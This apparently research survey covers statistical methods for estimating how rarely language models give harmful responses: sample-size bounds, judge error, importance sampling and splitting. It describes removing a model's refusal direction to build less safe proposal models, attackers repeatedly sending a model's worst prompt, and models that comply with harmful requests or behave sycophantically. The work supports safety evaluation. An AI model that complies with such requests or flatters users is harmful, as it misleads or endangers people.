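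Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when no events have been observed, and that analysts should use what they know. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%, which is a Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution. Their bound after the 167 patients is 0.11%. The prior is equivalent to data from only 28 patients, but it lowers the bound by a factor of 16.

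A developer could reason similarly from an earlier model's harm probability. This is sensible for internal decisions, but a regulator who doubts that the new model resembles the old one has no reason to accept the lower figure.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the test's false-positive rate. With that bound as the rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the average rate under a prior based on expert advice, it was 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the illness look less likely.

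The same mistake is possible when correcting for judge errors. Suppose a judge flags none of 3,000 harmless responses, so its false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, and then flags 100 of 100,000 responses in the real test, also 0.1%. Putting the upper bound into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives p = 0, even though all 100 flagged responses could be harmful. A cautious upper bound on p assumes a false-positive rate of zero.

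### How many clean samples a claim takes

Solving the exact formula for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. This is the number of samples, all harmless, needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful responses is below p. The table also gives a rough cost.

| Limit on p, 95% confidence | Clean samples per prompt | Cost for one prompt | Cost for 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
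| 1% (10⁻²) | 299 | $8 | $2,400 |
| 0.1% (10⁻³) | 2,995 | $81 | $24,000 |
| 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | 29,956 | $810 | $240,000 |
| 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 2,995,731 | $81,000 | $24 million |

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only 54% more samples at any limit. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) arrives at the same 299 for a benchmark that asks each prompt once, where the limit applies to the harm rate of the whole benchmark rather than of a single prompt.

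The costs in the table assume about 600 input tokens and 300 output tokens for each response, plus 800 and 100 for the judge. These token counts come from *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one sample costs 2.7 cents if that model is both the tested model and the judge. Anthropic offered batch processing of its 5.1 generation at half the standard price, and the same discount would halve the costs in the table. A smaller judge would also lower them. If the model reasons at length and writes 3,000 tokens per response instead of 300, a sample costs about 13.5 cents. The limit of 10⁻⁴ is therefore affordable for a handful of prompts, but most budgets can't cover 10⁻⁶ for a whole benchmark.

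The sample sizes in the table are enough only if the run has no harmful responses, which is unlikely unless p is well below the limit. A run of that length has none 22% of the time if p is half the limit, 74% if p is a tenth of it, and 97% if p is a hundredth. A test that needs 2,995 harmless responses to show that p is below 0.1% is therefore a poor choice for a developer who expects p to be around 0.05%. If one response is harmful, the same claim takes about 4,740 samples in total. A tester who wants the option of extending the run in that case has to allow for it in the error rate from the start, as with any repeated check.

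If the judge detects only 80% of harmful responses, the upper bound on the true p is the bound on the measured rate divided by 0.8. With 299 samples and no flags, that bound is 1.25% instead of 1%, and lowering it to 1% takes 373 samples. False positives leave the bound valid but can make a run with no flags very unlikely. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a model that never produces a harmful response has only a 5% chance of producing 2,995 responses without a flag.

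### Why three or ten samples can seem enough

Larsen recommends at least 3 samples per prompt for a benchmark and 10 or more for a decision to deploy, far fewer than in the table. The recommendation is based on the 20 responses Llama-3.1-8B gave to each prompt in the temperature tests, five at each temperature. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Larsen treated the most common of a prompt's 20 labels as the correct one. Larsen then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 20 responses and checked whether their most common label was the same.

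| Responses drawn | Same majority label as all 20 | Bound on p if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 45% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 100% | 14% |

The middle column reaches 100% automatically because the sample is then the full set. The other figures are probably slightly too high, because the smaller samples come from the same responses that define the correct answer. Agreement also depends on temperature. At temperature 1.0, one response matched the majority of the five seeds for 90.3% of prompts and three matched it for 94.8%, compared with 98.7% for a single response under greedy decoding. An October 2026 revision therefore suggests one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures.

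Larsen's figures describe what the model usually does with a prompt. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response 10% of the time, so an operator who receives it 10,000 times would get about 1,000 harmful answers. The prompt's majority label is a refusal, and three samples will give that label 97% of the time. But three samples will include a harmful response only 27% of the time, and even ten will miss it in 35% of tests. The majority standard counts these tests with no harmful responses as successes because the model usually refuses.

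Ten samples with no harmful responses therefore support the claim that p is below about 26%. That bound is enough to separate prompts a model mostly refuses from prompts it mostly answers, but it is far too weak to base a deployment decision on.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. Among 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully complying response, the median was two attempts. This median describes only combinations that comply often, because one that complies once in a thousand tries would almost always show no compliance in 20 responses and so be left out of the calculation.

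In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found no failures in 81.7% of combinations of prompt and model when each was sampled three times at temperature 0. Incoherent text counted as a failure. Some of those prompts failed when sampled more times, and most estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples. An estimate that has settled at zero is still weak evidence about rare failures, because 50 clean samples are consistent with a p of up to 5.8%.

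### When every prompt comes out clean

Now suppose a tester draws 100 samples for each of 300 prompts and finds no harmful response among the 30,000. The harm probabilities p₁ to p₃₀₀ may all differ, so the chance of this result is

[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₃₀₀)]¹⁰⁰

For a given average, a product of positive numbers is largest when they are all equal. The chance of a test with no harmful responses is therefore at most (1 − p̄)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, where p̄ is the mean of the 300 harm probabilities. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.01% (10⁻⁴) on the mean, the same bound as if all 30,000 samples had come from one prompt.

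The bound on the worst prompt is much weaker. If one prompt had a harm probability of p and the other 299 had none, the chance of seeing no harmful responses would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% at p = 2.95%. Samples from the other prompts don't tighten this bound. Both bounds hold because the 300 harm probabilities probably add up to no more than about 3%. That total could be spread evenly, at 0.01% each, or belong to a single prompt.

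The mean rate of harmful responses is the relevant measure for an operator whose users send the 300 prompts equally often. An attacker, however, can pick the worst prompt and keep sending it. If that prompt has p = 2.95%, 100 attempts would produce at least one harmful response with 95% probability. Zero harmful responses in the test are therefore compatible with both a very low mean rate and a prompt that is easy to exploit.

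How the tester divides 30,000 samples among prompts affects only the second bound:

| Prompts × samples each, all clean | Bound on mean p | Bound on worst p |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 × 1 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 3,000 × 10 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 300 × 100 | 0.01% | 2.95% |
| 30 × 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.30% |

A benchmark with one response per prompt corresponds to the top row of the table. No matter how many prompts it has, a perfect score can't rule out that one of them produces a harmful response almost every time. Using fewer prompts with more samples each gives a tighter bound on the highest harmful-response rate among them, but the test then covers fewer kinds of request. All these bounds apply to the prompts tested and don't by themselves extend to other prompts.

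The bound on the mean has to come from the pooled count. Averaging the 300 separate bounds would give 2.95%, about 300 times too high, because it assumes that every prompt's rate is at its upper bound at once. Quigley and colleagues list this compounded pessimism among the main shortcomings of the rule of three.

### Picking out the clean prompts afterwards

The 2.95% bound on the worst prompt needs no correction for the number of prompts if none of them produces a harmful response in testing. The tester does need a correction if some prompts produce harmful responses and the claim covers only the rest. An operator might make such a claim to compile a list of requests that the model handles safely, or to decide which topics need an extra filter.

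Suppose all 300 prompts have p = 3%. Each has a 4.8% chance of giving 100 clean responses, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, so about 14 of them will look clean. For each of those, the rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95%, which is below the true 3%. The bound is wrong for only about 5% of the 300 prompts, as 95% confidence allows, but it is wrong for every prompt the operator kept for looking clean.

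The 286 prompts that failed should make the operator suspicious. In a real test the warning is less obvious, because most prompts may be safe and only a few have a p of 3%. Most prompts on the clean list will then be safe, but nobody can tell from the results which few are not.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of prompts. For 300 prompts and a total error of 5%, each prompt gets 0.05/300, or one in 6,000. To certify p below 1%, the tester needs enough samples that a prompt with p = 1% would come out clean no more than once in 6,000 tests:

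n = ln(0.05/300) / ln(0.99) = 866 (rounded up)

With 866 samples per prompt, there is at most a 5% chance that even one prompt with a p of 1% or more ends up on the clean list, regardless of which or how many prompts come out clean. This takes 259,800 samples in all, about $7,000 at the prices above, compared with 89,700 samples at 299 per prompt. The number of samples needed per prompt grows slowly with the size of the benchmark, and 3,000 prompts would need 1,095 each. For the original 100 samples per prompt, the corrected bound is 8.3%, nearly three times the uncorrected one.

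When few prompts survive a first round, drawing fresh samples is a more efficient solution. The operator could use the first 100 samples per prompt only to choose the 14 candidates, then restart the count from zero. With a correction for 14 prompts instead of 300, a bound of 1% requires 561 new clean samples per candidate. The two rounds together need about 38,000 samples. If most of the 300 prompts pass the first round, as they would with a well-trained model, the saving disappears and it is better to draw all 866 samples per prompt at once.

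The same problem arises when a developer tries many versions of a model or system prompt and reports the best. If 20 versions of a system prompt all leave p at 3% for some request, there is a 62% chance that at least one gives 100 clean responses in 100 samples. The developer can fix this in the same way, by drawing new samples from the chosen version.

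## Estimating rare harm with a less safe version of the model

When p is very small, almost all the responses collected by plain sampling are refusals. Developers can usually make a version of the same model that refuses much less often, so harmful responses are easy to collect from it. Because this version produces them more often than the original does, the count has to be corrected. A tester who can run both models can do this by weighting each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. This method, called importance sampling, has long been used to estimate the probability of rare failures.

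### Weighting the harmful responses

The less safe version is the proposal model. Let P(x) be the probability of response x under the tested model and Q(x) its probability under the proposal model. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. The tester draws n responses from the proposal model, gives each harmful one the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), adds up these weights and divides by n:

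estimate = (1/n) × sum of w(x)h(x) over the n responses

If the proposal model writes a particular harmful response 500 times as often as the tested model, each copy counts as 1/500 of a harmful response.

The estimate is right on average. To see this, take a single draw. It is response x with probability Q(x), and it then contributes w(x)h(x), so its average contribution is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x)h(x) = p

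where the sums run over all possible responses. Q cancels, and the average of n such contributions is also p. The proof works for any proposal model that gives some probability to every harmful response the tested model can write. P(x) has to include the temperature and truncation rules of the product, since otherwise the result is the harm probability under different sampling settings.

Here is an example with only four possible responses, where the true p is 0.001:

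| Response | Tested model, P | Proposal model, Q | Weight, P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.990 | 0.40 | 2.475 |
| Harmless general advice | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Harmful, with a disclaimer | 0.0008 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Harmful, direct | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

If 52 of 100 draws from the proposal model are harmful, the estimate is 52 × 0.002/100 = 0.00104. The typical error with 100 draws is 10% of p. Plain sampling needs about 100,000 draws for the same precision, and 100 plain draws would contain no harmful response 90% of the time.

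The ideal proposal model would write only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model does, so that Q(x) = P(x)h(x)/p. In the example, it would write a disclaimer 80% of the time and a direct answer 20% of the time. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would be enough to find p. Nobody can build this model without already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. The proposal model in the table has the ideal 4-to-1 ratio between the two kinds of harmful response and differs from the ideal only because half of its output is harmless.

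On average, the judge's false alarms add as much to the estimate as they do in plain sampling, but the error is concentrated in a few runs. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals, most runs of 100 draws contain no false alarm, but one such refusal, with a weight of 2.475, raises the estimate to about 25 times the true value. These false alarms are easy to find because of their large weights, so a tester should read the flagged responses with the largest weights by hand.

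### Long responses and effective sample size

A good proposal model has to do two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the error. Let r be the share of the proposal model's responses that are harmful. The variance of the estimate, as a fraction of p², is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term is large when harmful responses are rare. D measures how much the proposal model's mix of harmful responses differs from the tested model's, and is zero if the proportions match. In the table, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so the bracketed expression equals 1, compared with 999 for plain sampling.

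Long responses make D hard to control. A response's weight, like its probability, is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the two models at each token multiply. Suppose the ratio P/Q varies independently from token to token by about 10% (a standard deviation of 0.1 in its logarithm). After 100 tokens, a weight one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is 2.7 times the median. After 400 tokens it is 7.4 times the median, and a few responses account for most of the total weight.

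Effective sample size measures how much this unevenness costs. It is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

taken over the harmful responses. Fifty equal weights give 50. If one of the fifty is as large as the other 49 together, the result is below 4. In the token example, 1,000 harmful responses are worth about 820 equally weighted ones if they are 20 tokens long, 370 at 100 tokens, and only 18 at 400.

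### When the proposal model misses a kind of harm

We can replace the proposal model in the table with one that is also harmful half the time but almost never adds a disclaimer. Of its responses, 49.9% are direct harmful answers and 0.1% are harmful answers with a disclaimer. The tested model's harmful responses usually include a disclaimer, so the weights are now 0.0004 for a direct harmful answer and 0.8 for one with a disclaimer.

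In 90% of runs of 100 draws, no disclaimer appears. The roughly 50 direct answers in such a run give an estimate of 0.0002, a fifth of the true value, with a standard error of only 0.00002. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 50, the maximum. In most of the other runs, one disclaimer appears, the estimate rises to about 0.008, and the effective sample size drops to 1. The estimate is correct when averaged over all runs, as the proof shows, but a tester who does one run will probably report an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

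The blunt model's errors could occur in practice. Angell and colleagues quote a harmful response in which Llama-3.1-8B first warns the user that making a fake passport is illegal. A version altered to stop refusing might rarely write that warning.

Effective sample size can detect uneven weights only among the responses in the sample. Yang and colleagues point out that it can stay high however badly the proposal model covers the responses that haven't been drawn. The usual standard error has the same weakness. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some fixed sample size, even on problems that need far more samples. The paper's bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem only establishes the problem in principle, but a simple coin-tossing example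 shows it with up to a million samples. The paper suggests checking the largest weight as a share of the total instead, but also gives a counterexample to this test, in which one outcome that almost never appears in the sample carries half of the total.

Estimates miss harm in the same way if the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues widened the definition in a story-writing test and reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method. The resulting estimate was 58% too low because the method had aimed its proposal model at the narrower definition.

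### How many samples importance sampling needs

The number of samples needed depends on how far the proposal model is from the ideal one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one, L, measures this difference. It is the average of ln(w(x)/p) over the harmful responses that the tested model would write. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs roughly eᴸ samples if ln(w(x)/p) is close to its average for most of those responses. With many more samples the estimate is close to p, but with many fewer it is usually too low, because the sample is missing responses that make up most of p.

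For plain sampling, every weight is 1, so eᴸ is 1/p, or 1,000 in the example. For the proposal model in the table, eᴸ is 2. In each case, a sample of eᴸ responses contains about one harmful response, so a precise estimate needs a multiple of eᴸ responses.

For the blunt model, the formula gives about 175, which is too low because a disclaimer appears only once in 1,000 draws. The proviso fails here because the weights take two very different values. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that doesn't need the proviso: n must be much larger than w(x)/p for nearly all the harmful responses that the tested model writes. For the blunt model, this ratio is 800 for four-fifths of those responses.

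Testers can also check this condition with plain sampling, which often finds a few harmful responses, at least on the less rare prompts. If the weights of those responses are much larger than the weights of the harmful responses from the proposal model, the proposal model is too unlikely to produce some of the tested model's harmful responses. In the example, the first disclaimer from the tested model would have a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.0004 for every response in the importance sample.

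### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal models by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They compare the activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then remove a fraction of it, from 0 to 1, at every layer. Removing more produces more harmful responses but also moves the model further from the tested one, so the weights become less even.

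Two adjustments bring the steered model closer to the tested one. The first is to average the two models' probabilities at each token, giving the tested model a share α. The resulting proposal can produce any response that the tested model can, and each token's ratio P/Q is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, that limit is 10, but the ratios multiply across tokens, so three tokens could still produce a weight of 1,000.

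The other adjustment is to have the steered model write the first few tokens and the tested model write the rest. After the switch, the ratio is exactly 1 at every token, so the weight depends only on the opening, however long the response is. This suits refusals because they usually begin in the first few words. If the switch comes too early, the tested model may go back to refusing.

The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point all need values. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the smallest L. Since

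L = constant − average of ln Q(x) over the tested model's harmful responses

the best setting is the one that gives those responses the highest average log-probability. Those responses are what the tester lacks, so the method estimates the average by importance sampling as well. It draws responses from proposal models with randomly chosen settings, weights them, and uses the same weighted responses to score every setting on a grid. Each score takes one pass of the model over the existing text, with no new sampling. A kind of harm that none of the random settings produces is missing from the scores too, so this step can't correct for it.

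For each tested model, the researchers chose one steering strength using 10% of the StrongREJECT requests, then used it for all the requests. In runs of 500 samples, the chosen strength had a lower average squared error than any alternative they compared, for every model.

### What the comparison with plain sampling covers

Angell and colleagues used the 10,000 plain samples per request described earlier as reference estimates. With 1,000 samples from the proposal model, most importance-sampling estimates agreed well with the references for all five models. The researchers estimate that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling; for example, it can estimate a p of about 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples. Importance sampling with 500 samples also gave a nonzero estimate of p for many more requests than plain sampling with 1,000.

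The saving is measured in samples, so it leaves out the extra computation needed to run the tested model over each response to get P(x), and to choose the settings. This extra computation is modest for a model tested on hundreds of prompts.

A more serious limit is the range of p that can be checked against the references. The smallest nonzero reference is one harmful response in 10,000, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, a factor of more than 200. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference of zero, which excluded 82% of all requests for Olmo-3-7B.

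Excluding requests that produced no harmful responses in the reference samples also distorts the comparison for the rarest harm that remains. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. A correct importance-sampling estimate would then look ten times too low, and would be hard to distinguish from one that really was too low because the proposal model missed some harmful responses. The results are therefore good evidence for importance sampling at p of about 10⁻³ and above, and weak evidence below 10⁻⁴. Later direct comparisons with splitting also found larger errors for importance sampling on several prompts.

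The researchers also tried harmless prompts that invite other kinds of misbehaviour. Twenty prompts invited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for instance by stating an opinion and asking the model to agree. Another twenty invited hallucination (making up facts), for instance by asking about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards the trait being tested. Another language model scored each response for coherence and for the trait, and a response counted if both scores were at least 50 out of 100.

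Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in both tests, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. So the method isn't limited to refusals. However, the researchers had to choose prompts that produced the traits often enough to give usable references, because an ordinary user's question would rarely produce either.

### Estimates too small to check

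Importance sampling can produce estimates far lower than plain sampling could confirm. For one StrongREJECT request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate a p of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. To show with 95% confidence that p is no higher, plain sampling would need about 600 billion responses, all harmless.

The figure could be right, or the proposal model's samples could have missed the way Phi-4 would usually fail. Suppose Phi-4 gives another kind of harmful response once in 100,000 tries, and the proposal model gives it once in 10,000. A run of 1,000 samples from the proposal model would miss it 90% of the time, and p would then be two million times the estimate.

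For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero. Here the rule of three bounds only the proposal model's rate of harmful responses, because a harmful response missing from its samples could have a very large weight. A tester who needs an upper limit on p should report the bound from plain samples alongside the importance-sampling estimate.

Much smaller estimates can be accurate when the proposal model is good, and Yang and colleagues found a way to check some of them. They estimate the probability that a particular token appears in a response. They make the proposal model by training the tested model to favour that token, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. To check the estimate, they average the tested model's probabilities for the token over ordinary responses, which gives an accurate reference even if the token never appears in them.

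The experiments used GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, with responses of 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training took another 38,400 responses per event. With training included, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

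Training a proposal model isn't worthwhile for more common events. When the event was three given words in a given order, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, plain sampling took less compute overall. The larger compute savings also relied on a training signal specific to the target token. Harmful advice can take many forms, and a signal that favours only some of them would produce the same kind of error as the blunt model above.

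### Earlier work on random inputs

Research on this problem in language models began with a simpler case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular next token, using random inputs and greedy decoding. Their models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than a chatbot has. They used eight types of input, each a string of independently drawn tokens, such as fragments of Python code or English words.

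For most combinations of model and input type, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. Each method was then limited to roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the four methods are importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling treats each position in the input separately and raises the probability of tokens that seem to make the target more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that make the target more likely only in combination.

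The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each sample's last-layer activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

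| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high, so even the best method on the largest model was often far from the true probability. The scores also somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true values of the other targets. A tester facing an unknown probability has no such values.

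Importance sampling was more accurate, but the other approach still interests Wu and Hilton because it doesn't need an example of the failure. They mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be impossible to run backwards. No search would find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. An estimator of this sort might cover failures that a proposal model misses. Their own estimator is limited by its assumption of independence. With many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers.

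### Extrapolating from partly safe models

Pernice and Aranguri avoid importance weights in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between a less safe version and the tested one, measures how often the less safe ones comply, and extends the trend to the tested model.

The intermediate models are blends of the two models' logits, the scores that a language model converts into token probabilities:

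blended logits = α × tested model's logits + (1 − α) × less safe model's logits

At α = 0 this is the less safe model and at α = 1 the tested one. The procedure for each prompt is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and go down in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each step, until at least half of them comply.
2. Go back up from there, drawing between 13 and 100 responses at each step, until a step has no compliant response.
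3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using the rates below 50%, and read off its value at α = 1.

For example, suppose 30% of responses comply at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7, a tenfold drop. If the trend continues, the rate at α = 1, the tested model, is 0.003%, or p = 3 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate doesn't require observing any harmful responses from the tested model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. Their less safe version was the same model with its refusal direction removed. They took prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and kept those that produced no compliant response in 100 tries. They then divided these prompts by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries. The method outperformed importance sampling, and it separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with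 up to 30 times as many responses.

The 30-fold saving applies to sorting prompts and may not carry over to estimating p. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the group that complied gets a higher estimate than one from the group that didn't, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The post plots the extrapolated and measured rates for some individual prompts but gives no average error. The evidence so far supports using the method to choose which prompts to sample more, but not to claim that a prompt's p is below some limit.

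The estimate of p is likely to have a sizeable error. In the example above, the 3% rate comes from three compliant responses out of 100. Two would have given an estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, and four would have given about 10⁻⁴. More points on the line reduce this noise, but they don't remove the bias that comes from leaving out steps with no compliant responses. If the true rate at some step is 0.5%, a batch of 100 responses has no compliant one 61% of the time. When the step is included, its measured rate is at least 1%, twice the true value. This makes the line too shallow and the estimate of p too high, which is the cautious direction.

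The straight line was observed for one pair of models, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge. No theory implies that the logarithm of the rate must keep falling steadily, and checking this on the part of the path nearest the tested model would take a lot of sampling. If the rate levels off there, perhaps because some harmful responses don't depend on the refusal direction, the extrapolated p will be too low.

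The comparison with importance sampling is also weaker than it looks, because the proposal model had the refusal direction fully removed and wrote the whole response. Angell and colleagues' method adjusts the steering strength, mixes in the tested model and can switch back to it after a few tokens to keep the weights even. Without those steps, the weights multiply over the full response, and the theory predicts poor results. Nobody has yet compared the error in p from Logit Path Extrapolation with the error from importance sampling with a tuned proposal model on the same prompts.

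Both approaches need the model's token probabilities and a less safe version to sample from. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but an outside tester who sees only the text of a commercial model's responses has to use plain sampling.

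## Estimating rare harm by splitting it into stages

Splitting breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare stages. At each stage, the tester copies the samples that got furthest and continues from the copies. The estimate of p is the product of the stage probabilities. Splitting can work with the tested model alone, while importance sampling needs a second model and usually gives too low an estimate if that model rarely writes some kind of harm that the tested model writes.

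### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose a prompt has p = 10⁻⁶ and every harmful response passes through six stages. It might open without a refusal, then agree to help, then name the materials, and so on until it is fully harmful. If one response in ten gets through each stage, then

p = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶

The tester starts 1,000 responses, of which about 100 pass the first stage. The tester then copies each of these about ten times to get 1,000 starting points for the second stage. The copies soon differ, because the model draws new random tokens for each. By the end of the sixth stage, the tester has used 6,000 samples. If these samples were all independent, each stage's measured fraction would have a typical error of 9.5%, and the product would have a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million responses to reach that precision, and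 6,000 plain samples would contain no harmful response 99.4% of the time.

The stage probabilities can differ from one in ten. With three stages of one in a hundred each, the same precision takes about 16,500 samples.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the same procedure for simulated networks. The simulator saves its state whenever a run crosses a threshold, and the next stage restarts from the saved states. Under ideal conditions, with independent samples, the product of the stage fractions equals the true probability on average. For a language model, the saved state is the text so far.

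Splitting only helps if some score rises before the harm appears. Many judges give zero to every response that isn't harmful. With such a judge, the first stage would already have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and splitting would be no better than plain sampling. The ideal score is v, the probability that a partial response will end up harmful if the model continues it. Nobody knows v, since its value for an empty response is p, the quantity being estimated, so each method needs a substitute.

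A poor substitute can leave out some harmful responses. In the example above, a response that opens with a refusal but complies later would fail the first stage, so the product would not include its probability.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling avoids this omission by keeping some partial responses at every level of the score. The method comes from simulations of proteins in the 1990s, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. They start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeat three steps at a series of checkpoints:

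1. Extend every partial response by a few tokens drawn from the tested model, leaving its weight unchanged.
2. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in harm.
3. Within each group, draw a chosen number of survivors at random, with chances proportional to their weights. The same partial response can come up several times or not at all. Divide the group's total weight equally among the survivors.

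After the last extension, the estimate of p is the total weight of the harmful responses. Liu and colleagues give every group about the same number of survivors, so a group with a tiny share of the weight gets as much computation as one with nearly all of it.

Suppose eight responses each have a weight of 1/8, and at the first checkpoint seven have begun to refuse and one has begun to comply. The seven refusals form one group and the complying response forms the other. Each group gets four survivors, which split the group's weight equally, so the four refusals have a weight of 7/32 each and the four copies of the complying response have 1/32 each. If two of those copies turn out harmful and nothing else does, the estimate is 2/32, or 6.25%.

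The estimate is right on average for any grouping. This can be shown by tracking the sum of each partial response's weight times its v. At the start, this total is p, because every response is empty, so every v equals p, and the weights add up to 1. Extending the responses leaves the total unchanged on average, because v for a partial response is the average of v over its possible continuations. The draw in step 3 also leaves it unchanged on average, because each partial response's copies have the same expected total weight as the original. At the end, v is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so the total is the estimate.

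The proof holds however the tester forms the groups. The tester can even change the grouping rule between checkpoints, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far and every occupied group keeps at least one survivor.

How far a single run is likely to be from p depends heavily on the grouping, however. In each group, step 3 adds a variance of

(W²/n) × (variance of v within the group)

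where W is the group's total weight and n its number of survivors. If all members of a group have the same v, it doesn't matter which of them survive. In the example, suppose v is 0.5 for the complying response and 0 for the refusals. With two groups, step 3 adds no error at all. If all eight responses were in one group, the complying one would disappear in 34% of draws, and step 3 alone would add an error of 5.8 percentage points to an estimate of 6.25%.

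Even with good groups, the estimate still depends partly on chance. The four complying copies share one opening, so they provide less information than four independent responses that began to comply. The final weights of a single run are therefore a poor guide to its error, and a tester should compare estimates from several independent runs.

A harm classifier's score is of little use when a response is only a few words long. Liu and colleagues therefore group early partial responses by the model's internal activations, using a standard clustering method, and switch to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint. This requires no extra training, but it does require access to the activations. If the activations are hidden, the tester can group partial responses by score alone, as long as they can make the model continue a given partial response.

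### Weighted Ensemble against plain sampling

In one test, Liu and colleagues asked TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, to continue a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet. They estimated how often a classifier would rate the continuation as highly toxic, using 14,336 samples in each of 40 runs with different random seeds. The gain in the table is the variance of plain sampling with 14,336 samples divided by the variance between runs. The gains for plain sampling and importance sampling are calculated here from the published figures.

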